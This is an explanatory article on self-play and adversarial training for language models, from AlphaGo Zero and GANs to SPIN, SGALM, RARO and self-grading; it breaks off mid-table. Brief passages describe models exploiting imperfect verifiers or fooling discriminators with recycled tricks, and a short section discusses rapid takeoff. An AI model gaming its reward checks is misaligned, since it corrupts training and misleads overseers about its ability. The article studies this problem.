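# Self-Play and Adversarial Self-Improvement in Language Models

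## The question and the ideas behind it

In self-play, a model trains with itself or a copy of itself as its opponent, partner or task-setter. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way, and researchers have since tried to get similar results with language models, the systems behind chatbots. Good human data is expensive and sometimes does not exist, and a model that could supply its own practice would need much less of it.

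In October 2020, a user of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, asked whether anyone had combined GPT-3 with a generative adversarial network (GAN). GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI had presented that May, and a GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The user imagined a second network that would generate questions for GPT-3 and classify its answers as correct or incorrect, so that GPT-3 could improve. The user also wondered whether the question made sense. It does, but it mixes several different proposals, and separating them requires knowing how a language model learns, what self-play achieved in board games, and how a GAN works.

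### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", after which the model should give "jumps" the highest probability, and then "over" once "jumps" has been added. The model's probability for a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Training changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that some passages become more probable.

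Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model processes a huge body of human writing, and at each position the training algorithm raises the probability of the token that came next. Nobody grades the model's answers at this stage, and the training target is what the human author wrote even when it is false. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained GPT-3 this way (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). It had 175 billion weights, ten times more than any earlier model of its type.

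Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands for a given task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but in text that shows the wanted behaviour. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3 without fine-tuning and put worked examples into its input instead, which raised its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, from 64.3% to 71.2%. The weights did not change, so the gain lasted only as long as the examples were in the input. The forum user wanted a lasting improvement, which means changing the weights.

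Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that best fits the forum user's idea. The model writes an answer, something outside the answer gives it a score, called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A simple version is the Self-Taught Reasoner. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes its steps as sampling answers from the model, discarding those with zero reward, and fine-tuning on the rest. Suppose a model gets a sum right in two attempts out of ten. Training on those two makes similar answers more likely, so the next ten attempts may include three or four correct ones.

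Two features of this procedure are important for self-play. First, the reward is usually one number for a whole answer, so it doesn't show which step in a long piece of reasoning went wrong. Second, the method can only reinforce answers that the model already produces occasionally. The tasks therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time, because there is nothing to fine-tune on if all ten attempts fail and little left to gain if all ten succeed.

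*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes two common sources of the score. One is a reward model, a separate network that learns to score answers from pairs that people have compared. The other is a fixed rule that checks the model's output against a reference answer. Both normally rely on people to supply the comparisons or the reference answers. The forum user proposes, in effect, that another network do this work and write the questions too.

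### Self-play in Go and chess

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had by then shown that a program could learn to play a board game without human examples. Its AlphaGo Lee, which had learned partly from the moves of human experts, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. AlphaGo Zero started as a network with random weights, so it played random moves at first, and it learned by playing against itself.

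The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

1. Before each move, the program runs a lookahead search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The network's outputs steer the search towards promising lines. The search returns its own probabilities for the moves, and these are usually much better than the network's.
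2. The program picks a move from the search's probabilities, then does the same for the other side, and carries on to the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner.
3. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual winner.
4. The new network steers the search in the next batch of games. It takes over only if it beats the best network so far in more than 55% of 400 test games.

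AlphaGo Zero's improvement depended heavily on search. On the Elo scale, a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, while its network alone was rated 3,055. The network could therefore always learn from moves chosen with search, which were better than those it chose alone. Training it to copy its own unaided moves would not have improved it.

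The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, after 36 hours, and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. After 40 days and 29 million games, a larger network won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which, unlike AlphaGo Zero, used human data and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Imitating experts and winning games turned out to be different skills. This matters for language models because pretraining gives them practice only in imitation.

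DeepMind then broadened the method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which applied a version called AlphaZero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, giving it only the rules of each. AlphaZero passed the leading chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the shogi program Elmo in under 2 hours and AlphaGo Lee in 8. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The training times are a little misleading, since 5,000 specialised processors were generating games in parallel. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. Only the learning method was general, though, because the team trained a separate network for each game and no skill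 carried over from chess to Go.

All three games provide fixed rules, a clear winner and an evenly matched opponent, which are easy to overlook because nobody had to build them. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules of Go, so its lookahead search could compute the exact position after any sequence of moves. A game ends when both sides pass, or after 722 moves at most, and a fixed scoring rule determines the winner, so a player cannot win by persuasion. The opponent is a copy of the current player and therefore about as strong, which keeps the games from being hopeless or trivial at every skill level. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the two copies cannot both profit from playing badly. Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applies most directly to games of this sort, in which the players' interests are strictly opposed and nothing on the board is hidden.

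Ordinary language tasks rarely have the clear outcomes that games do. An essay has no final position to score, and no rule settles whether advice was good. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) names checking as a fundamental challenge for self-play in language models, because a model can exploit an imperfect check, which corrupts its training and any choice of later tasks that depends on its results. This helps explain why, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes, most existing work on self-play deals with code and mathematics, where automatic checks give reliable rewards.

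### GANs and the three jobs of the second role

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also sets two players against each other, but its goal is to match existing data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. One network, the generator, turns random noise into samples such as images of handwritten digits. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data rather than the generator. Training alternates between them, so the discriminator gets better at telling real from fake while the generator gets better at producing fakes that pass. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In theory, the contest ends when the fakes match the real data so closely that the discriminator can do no better than chance. The generator gets no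 reward for surpassing the data, whereas AlphaGo Zero had no human standard to stop at.

By comparison, the forum user's scheme is hardly a GAN, because its second network was to mark answers right or wrong, which a discriminator does not do. One reply moved the idea closer to the original by suggesting a network that would try to tell GPT-3's text from human text. Whether one model could usefully play both parts, given the compute needed to generate text during training, is a separate question. But the discussion had already touched on three different jobs for the second role, which a small example can help distinguish. Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model answers 418. The correct answer is 408.

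A discriminator has to decide whether a person or a machine wrote the answer, so it measures how closely the answer resembles the data. People often make slips like this one, so a good discriminator could accept 418. It could also reject a correct answer for being too neatly laid out. Brown and colleagues found that human readers had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, but that finding concerns how the articles read, not their accuracy.

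A judge has to tell good answers from bad, so it should reject 418 as the answer to 17 × 24, however human it looks. But the judge is itself a model, often the one that wrote the answer, which makes its verdict hard to trust. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a single model to both ask and answer questions, which is close to what the forum user had in mind. The paper points out that there is no inherent reason to trust the asker's solution over the answerer's when both start from the same pretrained model. For problems where checking an answer is not much easier than finding one, the method uses a majority vote, in which the model answers several times and earns a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. This self-consistency reward measures agreement without access to the truth, so if the model's most common answer is 418, it is rewarded for answering 418. A verifier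 avoids this weakness because it checks the answer outside the model, for example by running a program, passing a proof to a proof checker, or using a calculator for 17 × 24.

The problem setter, which research papers also call the proposer, challenger or conjecturer, writes the questions. In the usual arrangement, which *CompassPlay* (2026) describes, the problem setter writes a task, the solver makes several attempts, and a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the problem setter commonly earns one minus the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that are correct. If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the problem setter earns 0.75; if it succeeds in six, the problem setter earns 0.25. The formula applies only to tasks with at least one success and one failure, which excludes trivial and apparently impossible tasks.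 The problem setter's reward has to keep the difficulty right, whereas in Go, playing against a copy of itself gave the player the right difficulty without a reward designed for that purpose.

The two roles also have different objectives. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the solver's objective is to complete tasks, and the problem setter's is to make tasks that are hard for the current solver. Neither objective establishes the right answer, which comes there from running a program and recording its output. A problem setter therefore still needs a judge or a verifier, and a loop can have excellent problems but worthless marking, or excellent marking but worthless problems.

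The forum user's second network would have served as both problem setter and judge. Despite the reference to GANs, the design had no discriminator.

### Rapid takeoff

Rapid takeoff means a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman general ability within days to months, rather than years or decades. A self-improving loop raises this possibility because each round's output becomes the next round's training material, so training doesn't have to wait for people to write or grade anything. Silver and Hassabis (2017) described such a cycle in *AlphaGo Zero*, where stronger play produced better games to train on, which strengthened play further. The system went from random moves to superhuman strength at Go in days. Whether anything comparable could happen with general ability is disputed.

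## Training one model to write text and to spot its own

Researchers had already spent several years training small text models against detectors, mostly without success, when the 2020 forum reply proposed a network to detect GPT-3's text. They have since returned to the idea with large pretrained models, and in some of the newer systems one set of weights both writes text and detects its own. How much such a system can improve depends on whether training a writer against a detector works on text at all and, if it does, where that training ends. The end point has a mathematical description, which also helps in interpreting the experiments.

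### Where the contest ends

Goodfellow and colleagues defined the contest with a single quantity, V, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers:

V = E_data[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

Here D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample x is real, E_data averages over real samples, and E_gen averages over generated ones. V approaches its maximum of zero as scores approach 1 for real samples and 0 for generated ones. The discriminator takes one or more training steps for each generator step.

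Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator trains until it cannot improve. If a sample x has probability p_data(x) in the real data and p_gen(x) under the generator, its contribution to V is p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)). Elementary calculus puts the maximum of that expression at

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

The best discriminator therefore depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on whether the text is correct. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, the discriminator's output moves towards one where the data distribution gives the higher probability, towards zero where the generator does, and equals one half where the two are equal.

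Suppose people have answered a set of questions and got 70% of them right, while the generator gets 50% right. Suppose also that all right answers look alike and all wrong answers look alike, so the discriminator can only tell answers apart by whether they are right. The best discriminator then gives a right answer a score of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583 and a wrong one 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. The generator can raise its average score by being right more often. The table gives the best discriminator's scores as the generator's accuracy changes.

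| Generator's accuracy | Score of a right answer | Score of a wrong answer | Push on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.375 | Towards more right answers |
| 60% | 0.538 | 0.429 | Towards more right answers |
| 70% | 0.500 | 0.500 | None |
| 90% | 0.438 | 0.750 | Towards more wrong answers |

Once 70% of the generator's answers are correct, the contest can no longer improve it. At 90%, the contest makes it worse, because wrong answers are then rarer in its output than in the human data and so look more human.

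Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, in general, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence when the discriminator is the best possible. This divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The generator is trained to lower V, so training can end only where the generator matches the data. In the example, V is −1.344 when the generator is right half the time, and it falls to its minimum of −1.386 at 70%.

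The proof that training reaches this point needs strong assumptions: unlimited capacity in both networks, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and small changes to the generator. Without them, training can oscillate. For example, if the discriminator is frozen at scores of 0.583 for right answers and 0.375 for wrong ones, the generator does best by being right every time. Retraining the discriminator would then push the score of a wrong answer up to 1, and the generator would shift back toward wrong answers. Mode collapse is another common failure, in which the generator produces a narrow range of samples that happen to fool the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that training the generator too long without updating the discriminator could cause this.

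### Why early GANs did poorly on text

GANs soon produced realistic images, but text was much harder. An image generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how slight changes to each pixel would make the image look more real. Tokens can't be changed slightly, because the vocabulary has no token a small step from "cat" toward "dog".

In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to get a training signal past the discrete tokens. They treated each token as a move in a game and used the discriminator's score for the finished sentence as the reward. To estimate the worth of a token in the middle of a sentence, their program completed the sentence several times at random and averaged the discriminator's scores. The resulting signal is noisy. Before this adversarial training, they trained the generator by ordinary next-token prediction.

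The method is also slow. In ordinary pretraining the text already exists, so a Transformer (the network design behind GPT-3) can process every position in a passage at once. A GAN's generator has to write its own samples during training, so a 500-token passage takes 500 runs of the model, one after another. Random completions multiply the number of runs. *InitialGAN* (2022) lists training speed among the most notable limitations of language GANs and notes that parallel designs like the Transformer cannot remove it.

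For a while the results seemed to justify the cost. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that the usual comparison was flawed. Many papers measured only the quality of individual samples, so a model that repeated one good sentence for ever would have scored very well. Any language model can trade variety for quality by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours the most probable tokens. Caccia and colleagues compared published results on a synthetic task in which a fixed network supplied the "real" data, so that the likelihood of any generated sentence was computable. Lower numbers are better:

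| Model | Score on the synthetic task |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| Best GAN in the comparison | 6.91 |
| Next-token prediction, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Next-token prediction, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Next-token prediction, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

An ordinary model trained on next-token prediction beat all the GANs when its temperature was turned down. Caccia and colleagues then measured quality and diversity together over a range of temperatures, and the ordinary model matched or beat the GANs throughout. They had given it only 50 tuning trials, compared with 300 for their own GAN. Most of the official GAN implementations they tried were prone to extreme mode collapse.

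There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from GANs here. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai argued in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?* (2022) that next-token prediction already makes a model's text hard to distinguish from the data, and does so more directly. Their simplest example is a model that stores only how often each word occurs. One can train it directly by counting the words in the data, or adversarially by generating text, finding that "the" appears too rarely, raising its probability, and repeating. If the adversarial method converges, it reaches the same frequencies as counting. They proved similar results for a much wider class of models, including neural networks with the kind of output layer that language models use.

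The equivalence requires the generator and the discriminator to be about equally expressive. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate what happens otherwise with a model that can only spread human ages evenly between zero and some maximum. Likelihood training has to set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person, because a lower maximum would give that age zero probability. The model then puts 17% of people above 100, which any discriminator would detect. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues do not claim that likelihood training is better for every problem.

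Their argument seems right about the optimum, but real models stop well short of it, and two methods with the same optimum can produce different models in practice. For example, next-token prediction always gives the model human text to continue, so the model gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. The early text GANs were also tiny by current standards, and may have failed as much because of their size as because of the method.

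Carlsson, Broberg and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *Branch-GAN* (2024). They started the generator and the discriminator from the same pretrained Transformer. The generator wrote 32 continuations from each real passage in parallel, each 16 tokens long, which greatly reduced the computation needed for sampling and gave a training signal at nearly every token. They also kept training on ordinary next-token prediction. Human raters judged the 1-billion-weight Branch-GAN's continuations at least as good as the originals in 68.7% of comparisons on Wikipedia text and 76.0% on fiction. The figures for an ordinary 6.9-billion-weight model from the same family were 24.0% and 27.3%.

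The improvement came with a rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 20.3 for the ordinary 1-billion-weight model to 51.5 for Branch-GAN. Most of Branch-GAN's good results were ties. On Wikipedia text, it tied with the original in 54.3% of comparisons and won only 11.7%, roughly as one would expect from training that rewards a model for matching its data.

### SPIN and the previous version as opponent

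*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that needs only one network where Branch-GAN used two. The model plays against its own earlier version. SPIN starts from a fine-tuned model and a set of prompts with reference answers, and repeats three steps.

1. The current model writes its own answer to each prompt.
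2. A copy of the model trains to separate the reference answers from these self-written ones.
3. The trained copy becomes the current model and writes the answers for the next round.

In the second step, the model itself serves as the discriminator. An answer's "realness" score is a constant λ times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the new model gives the answer and the probability the old model gave it. Training widens the gap between the reference answer's score and the self-written answer's score. This requires making reference answers more probable relative to self-written ones, so the same change to the weights makes the model better at both telling the two apart and imitating the data.

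Chen and colleagues proved that the process has no reason to stop until the model matches the data. If the two already match, another round changes nothing. If they differ, some value of λ allows a further improvement. For the loss function they used, they also derived the result of a perfectly trained round:

p_new is proportional to p_old × (p_data / p_old)^(1/λ)

In the earlier example, λ = 1 takes the model from 50% to 70% in a single round. With λ = 2, its accuracy rises from 50% to 60.4%, then 65.4%, then 67.7%, approaching 70% by smaller steps each round. The proof assumes that the model can represent the data distribution exactly and that each round finds the best possible weights.

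The experiments followed a similar curve. Chen and colleagues used a model with 7 billion weights and 50,000 prompts from dialogues it had already been trained on. Its average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. More supervised fine-tuning on the same data added less than one point. After one round, the SPIN model scored about as well as a model trained on about 62,000 additional comparisons between answers, and after two rounds it scored higher.

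The paper describes the reference answers as human, but they came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models had generated. This complicates the claim that the model improved without stronger help, because part of what SPIN achieved was a closer imitation of those models. The mathematics still holds, since p_data can be any fixed source of text, but the quality of that source limits how much the model can improve, whether or not a person wrote it.

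Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model, and suggest a target that changes over time as a possible way past it.

### SGALM and one set of weights in both roles

*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) describes SGALM, a system in which one language model writes samples when given one prompt and classifies them when given another. SGALM is much closer to a GAN than SPIN is, because SPIN compares a model with its past self and never has it judge whether a text is real.

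As the generator, the model receives four real examples drawn at random from the training set and an instruction to write a new one in the same pattern. For school mathematics, the new example includes a problem and its worked solution. Drawing the examples at random varies the model's input, as random noise does in an image GAN, because a training set of a few thousand problems contains an enormous number of different groups of four.

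As the discriminator, the model receives a single example and has to answer with one word, "Real" for human-written or "Fake" for machine-written. The score does not depend on which word the model would pick. Wu and colleagues take the probabilities of both words and compute

D(x) = P(Real) / (P(Real) + P(Fake))

This gives a continuous number between 0 and 1 without adding anything to the network.

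Each round then has two updates. The discrimination update keeps the generated samples fixed and raises D on real examples while lowering it on generated ones. The generation update scores samples with a frozen copy of the discriminator and makes high-scoring samples more probable. When both roles share the same weights, the role not being trained must be frozen. Otherwise the model could improve its score as a discriminator by writing worse samples, or its score as a generator by getting worse at detecting them.

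Sampling, the old objection to text GANs, took a modest amount of compute. On four GPUs, a round on the mathematics set required 0.4 hours of generation and 1.1 hours of training. Fine-tuning keeps the amount of sampling small because a round needs only as many samples as the training set contains (7,470 here), whereas pretraining needs a huge body of text.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained separate versions for school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and short Python programming tasks (MBPP). The table gives accuracy in percent, with reported errors of 1.1 to 2.0 points.

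| Training method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.95 | 48.04 | 72.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.61 | 51.39 | 71.60 |
| SPIN | 69.29 | 48.85 | 71.21 |
| SGALM, discrimination updates only | 69.83 | 49.24 | 73.15 |
| SGALM, generation updates only | 70.58 | 52.58 | 73.54 |
| SGALM with two separate models | 72.65 | 51.65 | 76.26 |
| SGALM with one shared model | 72.71 | 53.02 | 75.10 |

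The shared model beat the original by 4.76 points on GSM8K, 4.98 on ARC-Challenge and 2.73 on MBPP. The first two gains are well outside the reported errors, while the third is less certain. The two-model version did better on MBPP, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a model with 3 billion weights lacks the capacity for both roles on harder tasks. Their explanation is plausible, but none of the differences between the two versions is large compared with the errors. It is safer to conclude that sharing the weights did no clear harm and took about half the training resources.

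Training the model only to spot fakes still made it somewhat better at answering questions, which supports the idea that the two skills overlap. Training it only to generate text produced 4.54 of the 4.98 points gained on ARC-Challenge. The discriminator was never trained in that version, so most of the gain on that test came from the original model's judgments of what looks real, and little came from the contest. The contest contributed more on GSM8K and MBPP.

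The contest was badly unbalanced in the discriminator's favour. Before training, the discriminator gave nearly everything a top score, averaging 0.992 for real examples and 0.985 for generated ones. After one round, real examples still averaged above 0.9, but generated ones had fallen below 0.2. In a sample taken after four rounds, the averages were 0.943 and 0.070. Memorisation does not explain the gap, because real examples the model had never processed scored about as high as those in its training set. The discriminator had learned to detect some general feature of machine writing, which Wu and colleagues could not identify when they read the samples.

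Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a discriminator that confidently rejects every fake leaves the generator with very little to learn from. In an ordinary GAN, engineers can weaken a discriminator that gets too far ahead, but here both roles use the same network. Wu and colleagues instead ranked the generated samples against each other, so a sample that scores only 0.10 still earns a positive reward if the batch averages 0.05.

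SGALM's convergence proof is much like the original GAN's and also assumes unlimited capacity. Under such ideal conditions, the contest would end with every sample scoring 0.5. The trained system's averages were 0.943 and 0.070, so the improvement in the table happened far from that end point. The experiment also didn't test the ceiling, because the worked solutions in GSM8K are almost all correct and a model that matched the data perfectly would score far above 72.71%.

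Realness and correctness can be only loosely connected. For example, a human-written problem in the training set asks for someone's age, and its clumsily worded solution reaches the correct answer, 96. Before any adversarial training, the model gave this example a realness score of about 0.00016.

Wu and colleagues report no mode collapse, although 28% of the mathematics problems in one sample began with a bakery. They note that the problems differed after the opening words and that the untrained model showed a similar tendency. A direct measure of diversity would have been more convincing.

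They also used the trained model to produce extra data for a smaller one. It wrote eight times as many problems as they needed, and they kept the one-eighth with the highest realness scores. Fine-tuning the smaller model on real problems alone gave 57.16% on GSM8K. Adding synthetic problems equal to one, two and four times the real set gave 58.25%, 59.56% and 59.73%. The same amounts of unfiltered problems from the original model gave 57.83%, 57.04% and 54.25%. Training the generator and filtering its output together prevented this decline, though the last doubling of the synthetic data added only 0.17 points.

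### Learned discriminators as rewards

In SGALM, the model writes whole examples. Other researchers have kept the questions fixed and used a discriminator to reward the answers, which is closer to the reinforcement learning now used to train models to reason.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) addresses tasks that have expert answers but no automatic check. Its method, RARO, also uses one model in both roles. As the generator, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the discriminator, it receives a different prompt showing that answer beside the expert's, and it must pick the expert's or declare a tie. The discriminator earns a reward for picking correctly, and the generator earns one when the discriminator picks wrongly. Both get a partial reward for a tie. Without that option, a discriminator facing two equally good answers would have to guess,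 and its guesses would add noise to the generator's training.

The table compares RARO with supervised fine-tuning on the same expert answers and with reinforcement learning from a verifier. In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of difficult math problems. The poetry figure is the share of comparisons with an expert's poem that the model won, with GPT-5 judging.

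| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion weights | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion weights | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion weights | 5.9% | 25.0% | No verifier exists |

RARO beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on all three. The expert data contain answers but no reasoning, so fine-tuning can only teach the model to produce the answer directly. RARO lets the model try its own reasoning and rewards reasoning that leads to expert-like answers. On Countdown, the model began to propose combinations, check them and backtrack when they failed.

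These results are consistent with the claim that a discriminator ignores correctness. If the experts are always right, p_data is zero for every wrong answer, so by the formula for D*, the best discriminator gives wrong answers a score of zero. In that case, resembling the data is the same as being correct. In RARO the discriminator also sees the expert's answer, which on a mathematics problem is close to having the answer key. Poetry has no answer key, so the target is the experts' poems, and the 7-billion-weight model lost to them three times out of four.

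A learned check still did worse than a real one, by 3.3 points on Countdown and 8.7 on DeepMath. RARO also learned more slowly on Countdown, because the discriminator has to become useful before the generator can learn from it. The generator also cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the discriminator, returning to old ones once the discriminator no longer caught them. To counter this, Cai and colleagues drew half of the discriminator's training material from a store of all past answers. Without this store, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-weight model on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. On poetry, the rewards of both roles kept oscillating during training, though quality rose overall.

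In the same tests, accuracy was 41.3% when one model played both roles and 39.4% when each role had its own model. The reported error is 1.9 points, so this is weak evidence that sharing a model helps, but as with SGALM, there was no penalty for sharing. The trained discriminator was also useful after training. When the same small model wrote 16 answers to each question and chose one by comparing them in pairs, its accuracy rose to 53.6%.

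In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had the discriminator judge reasoning in more detail. They cut each chain of reasoning into slices of at most about 320 tokens, and the discriminator, a second model, marked each slice as sound or unsound. The solver's reward was the share of its slices marked sound, plus a point if its final answer matched the known correct one. The discriminator earned rewards for telling the solver's slices from reference slices and for marks that agreed with whether the final answer was right.

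On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 7-billion-weight model improved from 54.0% to 61.3% and an 8-billion-weight model from 43.7% to 53.7%. The examination has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to two or three more problems solved. On an easier test, where the first model already scored 94.3%, it gained half a point. Liu and colleagues measured these gains against the starting models, so the gains combine the effects of the discriminator and of the correct answers. The design is no longer a pure GAN, because both roles learn partly from an answer key. Training would still reward the solver for getting more answers right after its reasoning had become indistinguishable from the reference.

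Discriminators are a more natural fit for distillation, where the goal is for a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. Companies often sell access to a model's text without revealing its token probabilities, so developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced GAD, which trains a discriminator to score the teacher's answers above the student's and uses its score as the student's reward. The student consistently did better than with plain fine-tuning and came close to the teacher.

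According to *SODA* (2026), before GAD's adversarial training starts, the student must go through a full pass of supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and the discriminator must get its own initial training. SeqGAN used the same precaution in 2016. *TAD* (2026) applies a related method to robot control, where the discriminator compares features of the robots' recorded behaviour and doesn't need separate initial training.

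### What would lift the limit

One model can evidently learn both to write text and to spot its own. SGALM and RARO each do this with shared weights, and neither clearly lost accuracy as a result. But a discriminator that separates real text from generated text pushes the model towards its training data. This is very useful when the data are better than the model, as they were in all of these experiments, but it stops helping once the model catches up.

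The limit applies to the distribution from which the model draws its answers, though sampling at a low temperature can sometimes improve accuracy a little. If the model is right in 70% of its attempts at every question, its most common answer is always right, and a low temperature will produce that answer. If it is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, a low temperature changes nothing. Further rounds of the contest would not help in either case.

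To go further, the generator needs a better target. The simplest way to provide one is to filter the data. In the example, removing the wrong answers from the human set raises p_data for a right answer to 100%, and the same contest then trains the generator toward that figure. Another way is to add a separate reward for correctness, as Liu and colleagues did, so that the generator can keep improving after it matches the data.

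Chen and colleagues proposed a target that improves as the model does, which would allow the most improvement. Suppose a model that is right 70% of the time makes three independent attempts at each question, and a verifier picks a correct one whenever there is one. The selected answers are right 97.3% of the time, and they can serve as the "real" samples in the next round. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way, using search to find better moves than its network chose alone. The discriminator cannot make this selection, because once the model matches its data, right and wrong answers both score 0.5. A judge or a verifier has to choose between them.

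## Letting a model grade its own answers

The cheapest way to get a judge is to let the model grade its own answers. In an online discussion in 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope described the loop that this would involve:

1. Train a model M on some initial data. Its answers then cover roughly the range of quality found in that data.
2. Sample many answers from M and keep those that a classifier C scores well.
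3. Train a new model, M', on the answers that C kept.
4. If C is a fine-tuned copy of M, fine-tune a copy of M' into a new classifier, C', which may be better than C.
5. Repeat.

C can be anything that scores answers, including a person or a program that runs tests. In chess, the rules settle who won, so C never misjudges a finished game. Pope argued that in most other fields C's scores eventually diverge from the answers' actual quality, and the loop then stops helping.

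Filtering raises the share of answers that C scores highly, which improves the model as long as C gives better answers higher scores. Once C scores the remaining good and bad answers the same, filtering keeps the same fraction of each, and training on them changes nothing. If C scores some kind of bad answer above good ones, each round makes the model worse. M' also inherits C's flaws, which is a safety problem as well as a limit on ability.

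### The generation-verification gap

When the model is its own judge, the loop can only work if the model recognises good answers better than it produces them. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a measurable quantity. Let f be the model that writes answers and g the model that judges them. The judge gives each answer y to a question x a score, and a rule turns that score into a weight w(x, y), for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Weighting f's answers produces a new distribution:

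f_filtered(y | x) is proportional to f(y | x) × w(x, y)

If J is the average quality of a model's answers, the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_filtered) − J(f)

On a mathematics test, J is the share of correct answers. If half of a model's answers are correct, and 65% of those that pass the judge are correct, the gap is 15 points. A round of training that imitates the filtered answers perfectly therefore adds 15 points. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the first example, the relative gap is 15 points out of a possible 50, or 30%.

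They measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model then judged its own answers by labelling them correct or incorrect, by reasoning and then giving a score, or by comparing them in a knockout tournament. With nearly every method, the weakest models had no positive gap on school and competition mathematics, even though some of their answers were correct. Among stronger models, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, at least when the judge reasoned before scoring. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

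Song and colleagues also varied the judge and the generator separately. A stronger judge widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect. A model that improves in both roles therefore becomes a better judge but also faces a harder judging task.

The gap also depends on the task. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen-2 on trivia questions and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Accuracy is in percent and the gap is in percentage points.

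| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion weights | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion weights | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

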